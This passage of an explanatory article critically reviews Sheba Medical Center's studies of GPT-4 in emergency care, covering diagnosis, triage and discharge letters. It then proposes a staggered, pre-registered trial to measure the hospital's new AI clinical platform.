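*ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, by Saban, Ben Haim and colleagues, including Sheba's director general, Yitshak Kreiss, studied 32 adults who were enrolled from January to April 2024 after walking into an emergency department. The patients received their usual care. While waiting for test results after their first examination, they gave ChatGPT-4 their own medical history. A physician who was not treating them also entered details from their files, without their names. An emergency specialist then compared the model's assessments with the treating doctors' without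 knowing which was which.

In 21.2% of cases, or about seven patients, ChatGPT-4 picked up details of the history that the doctor had not recorded. This is a point in favour of Project K's intake interview, although a doctor may have heard a detail and decided it wasn't worth writing down.

The model's suggested diagnoses agreed moderately well with the diagnoses at discharge. Kappa was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 0.90, so the real agreement could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

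ChatGPT-4 also recommended more tests and hospital admissions than the doctors did. Israel has few hospital beds, so unnecessary admissions could cancel out any time the model saves on paperwork. But the doctors were not necessarily right, because some of the extra admissions might have caught a problem. The researchers sensibly followed the patients for 30 days to look for unplanned care, but 32 patients are too few to show whether the extra admissions were needed.

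The small sample matters even more for safety. If the model made a dangerous mistake with one patient in a hundred, there would be about a 73% chance that no such mistake would occur in a study of this size. Saban and colleagues fairly describe their work as a feasibility study and call for larger studies.

ChatGPT-4 also received the findings of doctors who had already examined the patient, so the study can't show how well the model would have done alone. Because the treating doctors never saw its advice, the study also can't show whether the advice would have improved their decisions.

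Some of the same researchers also tested GPT-4 on triage. In *Evaluating Large Language Model-Assisted Emergency Triage*, Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues had the model score the urgency of 100 consecutive emergency patients and compared its scores with those of nurses and a senior clinician.

### GPT-4's discharge letters

A third study concerns paperwork, which is closer to what Sheba now wants from AI. *Empathy and clarity in GPT-4-Generated Emergency Department Discharge Letters* (Ben Haim, Livne and colleagues, 2024) covered the 72 patients who went home from Sheba's emergency department during one shift on 3 April 2024. GPT-4 received the Hebrew notes on each patient, without the doctor's discharge letter or identifying details. As instructed, it wrote its own letter in English first and then translated it into Hebrew.

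Seven physicians, five nurses and five patients read the two letters for each case side by side, without knowing that AI had written one of them. They preferred GPT-4's letter in 1,009 of 1,206 comparisons (83.7%). They also rated GPT-4's letters higher for empathy, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the doctors' letters. However, the patients found GPT-4's recommendations on what to do at home no clearer than the doctors'.

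The comparison slightly favored GPT-4. The researchers told it that they were comparing its empathy with that of physicians, and asked it to be empathetic. The doctors had written their letters during an ordinary shift, with other patients waiting, and didn't know that anyone would rate their empathy. A doctor with the same instructions and ten spare minutes might have done much better.

Three senior emergency physicians then rated each letter's accuracy, meaning how closely it matched the notes. The overall median was 5 for GPT-4's letters and 4 for the doctors' letters. But one of the three gave GPT-4's letters a median of 3 and scored at least a quarter of them 2 or lower. The preprint does not explain why. This physician may have applied a stricter standard or caught errors that the other two missed.

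A median also can't show how often a letter contained a serious mistake. If 71 letters were excellent and one listed a tenfold overdose, the median would still be excellent. Accuracy meant agreement with the notes, so a letter that repeated a doctor's error from the notes would have scored well.

The preprint also leaves unclear who wrote two of its example passages. Its text says the physician wrote a warm letter to a patient with a chronic condition and GPT-4 wrote a flat one, but its table of examples gives nearly the same two passages with the writers reversed. This discrepancy doesn't affect the ratings.

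*Digital Health* published the study a year later as *Evaluating empathy in GPT-4-generated vs. physician-written emergency department discharge letters* (Ben-Haim, Livne and colleagues, 2025). The abstract still includes the results on preference and empathy but no longer includes the claim about accuracy, which was the weakest part.

The researchers suggest that such letters could reduce doctors' workload, but they did not measure how long the work took. A doctor has to check a draft against the notes before signing it, and for a short emergency visit that could take nearly as long as writing the letter. Zimlichman, who now leads Sheba's AI strategy, was one of the researchers, so the hospital's management has known since 2024 what the study left unanswered.

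### Tsur's plan to measure the new platform

The study Avi Tsur said would accompany Sheba's new clinical platform is much more ambitious. Tsur told the November 2026 conference that finding out whether AI reduces workloads requires measuring over time instead of running isolated pilots, and that Sheba had recorded a baseline before the rollout. According to ynet, the baseline covers readmissions, staff burnout, coordination between doctors and nurses, and patient empowerment. One goal is for a patient to go home at 10 a.m. instead of 6 p.m.

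This would be a clear advance on the usual procedure at Sheba's data and AI hub. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub*, a profile by the consulting firm EY, quotes ARC's chief data scientist, Sigal Sina, as saying that the team tests a model internally, then externally, and then works out how to hand it to clinicians. Those tests can show whether a model predicts well, but not whether patients do better once doctors have it.

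Tsur did not name the platform, and Sheba did not list its ambient AI among the features of ChatGPT for Healthcare in the July release. In an undated website summary of the article *From Pilots to Clinical Practice*, Sheba says it has begun deploying a platform that gives clinicians medical literature and protocols at the point of care. Sheba described the OpenAI project in almost the same terms, but it does not name OpenAI in the summary either.

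For the Aidoc study, Kotovich and colleagues took their data from Chameleon, which was then Sheba's electronic health record. If Sheba still uses Chameleon, it can't use OpenAI's ready-made link to Epic and will need its own connection. That connection may affect how much doctors use the platform. Sina told EY that doctors want everything about a patient on one screen and don't want to open another application.

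### What the baseline can and can't show

Including readmissions is a good decision, because they would help show whether any shorter stays were too short. But Sheba's internal medicine departments had higher-than-average readmissions on the Health Ministry's 2025 index, and if that was partly due to chance, readmissions will probably fall somewhat even without the platform.

Burnout and patient empowerment are harder to measure. Researchers normally use questionnaires, but staff may answer more positively if they know management is proud of a new system, and the most exhausted may not answer at all. "Empowerment" could mean that patients feel informed, or that they can correctly say which drugs to take at home. The second is more useful to measure, and a pleasantly worded summary is less likely to skew the result. To measure coordination, Sheba could count how often nurses have to phone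 a doctor to clarify an instruction.

The measures Tsur named do not include wrong advice or how often doctors accept it, but these were examples, so the full study may cover both. Testing some doctors without the platform after a year would also be useful, given Tsur's concern about deskilling.

Tsur did not mention a registered protocol, a public document in which researchers commit to their main outcome and method before they see the results. This matters when a study has many measures. If Sheba tracks ten unrelated outcomes and the platform affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change. If the hospital can choose afterwards which results to emphasise, it will probably find something favourable to report. Publishing a protocol before the results are known would largely prevent this.

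With only a baseline, Sheba could also make only a before-and-after comparison, like the one used to report shorter stays at Ichilov. The Aidoc researchers could partly address this limitation by examining patients whose scans the software did not analyse. There would be no such patients with a platform used in every department, so Sheba would have to create a comparison by controlling when each ward starts using it.

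### An example with staggered starting dates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose patients on Sheba's internal medicine wards stay 110 hours on average in January and February, when many are elderly and have flu. On 1 March every ward gets the platform, and over the next two months the average falls to 100 hours. The hospital announces that AI has saved ten hours per patient.

But flu also declines in March. If that alone would have cut the average stay to 104 hours, the platform accounts for only four hours of the reduction and the season for the other six. Even if the platform had no effect, stays would have fallen by six hours, and a hospital with only a baseline could not have known whether the platform was the cause.

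Now suppose instead that Sheba divides twelve similar wards into three groups by lot. Group A starts in March, group B in May and group C in July. Average stays, in hours, might look like this:

| Months | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| March–April | 100 (AI) | 104 | 104 |
| May–June | 97 (AI) | 97 (AI) | 101 |
| July–August | 96 (AI) | 96 (AI) | 96 (AI) |

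In March and April, group A's patients leave four hours earlier than the others, although the season is the same for all groups. In May, group B gets the platform and its patients start leaving as early as group A's, while patients in group C, which still doesn't have it, leave four hours later. Comparing the groups within each period shows the effect of the platform, and tracking the wards still waiting for it shows the effect of the season. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

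The order in which wards start has to be drawn by lot. If wards could volunteer, the most enthusiastic and best organised would probably start first, and their patients' stays might have become shorter anyway. If management began with the wards in the most trouble, some of those would have improved without ChatGPT.

In practice, ward averages can move by several hours from month to month for no obvious reason, so twelve wards might be too few to detect a four-hour saving. The analysis would also have to account for patients on one ward sharing the same doctors and nurses, because this makes a thousand patients on one ward much weaker evidence than a thousand spread over twenty.

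Doctors also move between wards and take their phones with them. If a resident with an account from group A spends April in group C, some of group C's patients get the benefit too, and the measured effect shrinks. Sheba could limit this by keeping residents in one group during the trial. OpenAI may release a new model halfway through, and the later groups would then start with a different product. The researchers would at least need to record which version each ward was using.

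New users need time to learn. At Penda Health, treatment errors barely fell in the first month and fell more after the clinics began coaching their staff. Sheba could leave each ward's first month out of the main analysis if it decided to do so in advance.

Sheba's other AI projects could also distort the results. The hospital says it already forecasts demand for beds and uses a system called Beyonder to find patients it can treat at home through its virtual hospital. Both could shorten stays. If they expanded across the hospital during the rollout, a before-and-after study would include their effect in its estimate for the new platform, but in a staggered study the effect would be the same for all three groups.

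Staggering the rollout would be little extra burden for Sheba, because a hospital with about 2,000 beds can hardly train everyone in the same week. Every ward would eventually get the platform, and the hospital could stop if the first group had problems. Tsur, who once told EY that the challenge with an AI model was "to persuade the world" rather than colleagues at Sheba, has a strong reason to want a design like this. If some wards have already started, Sheba could still draw lots to set the order for the rest, but the comparison is only possible while some wards lack the platform.
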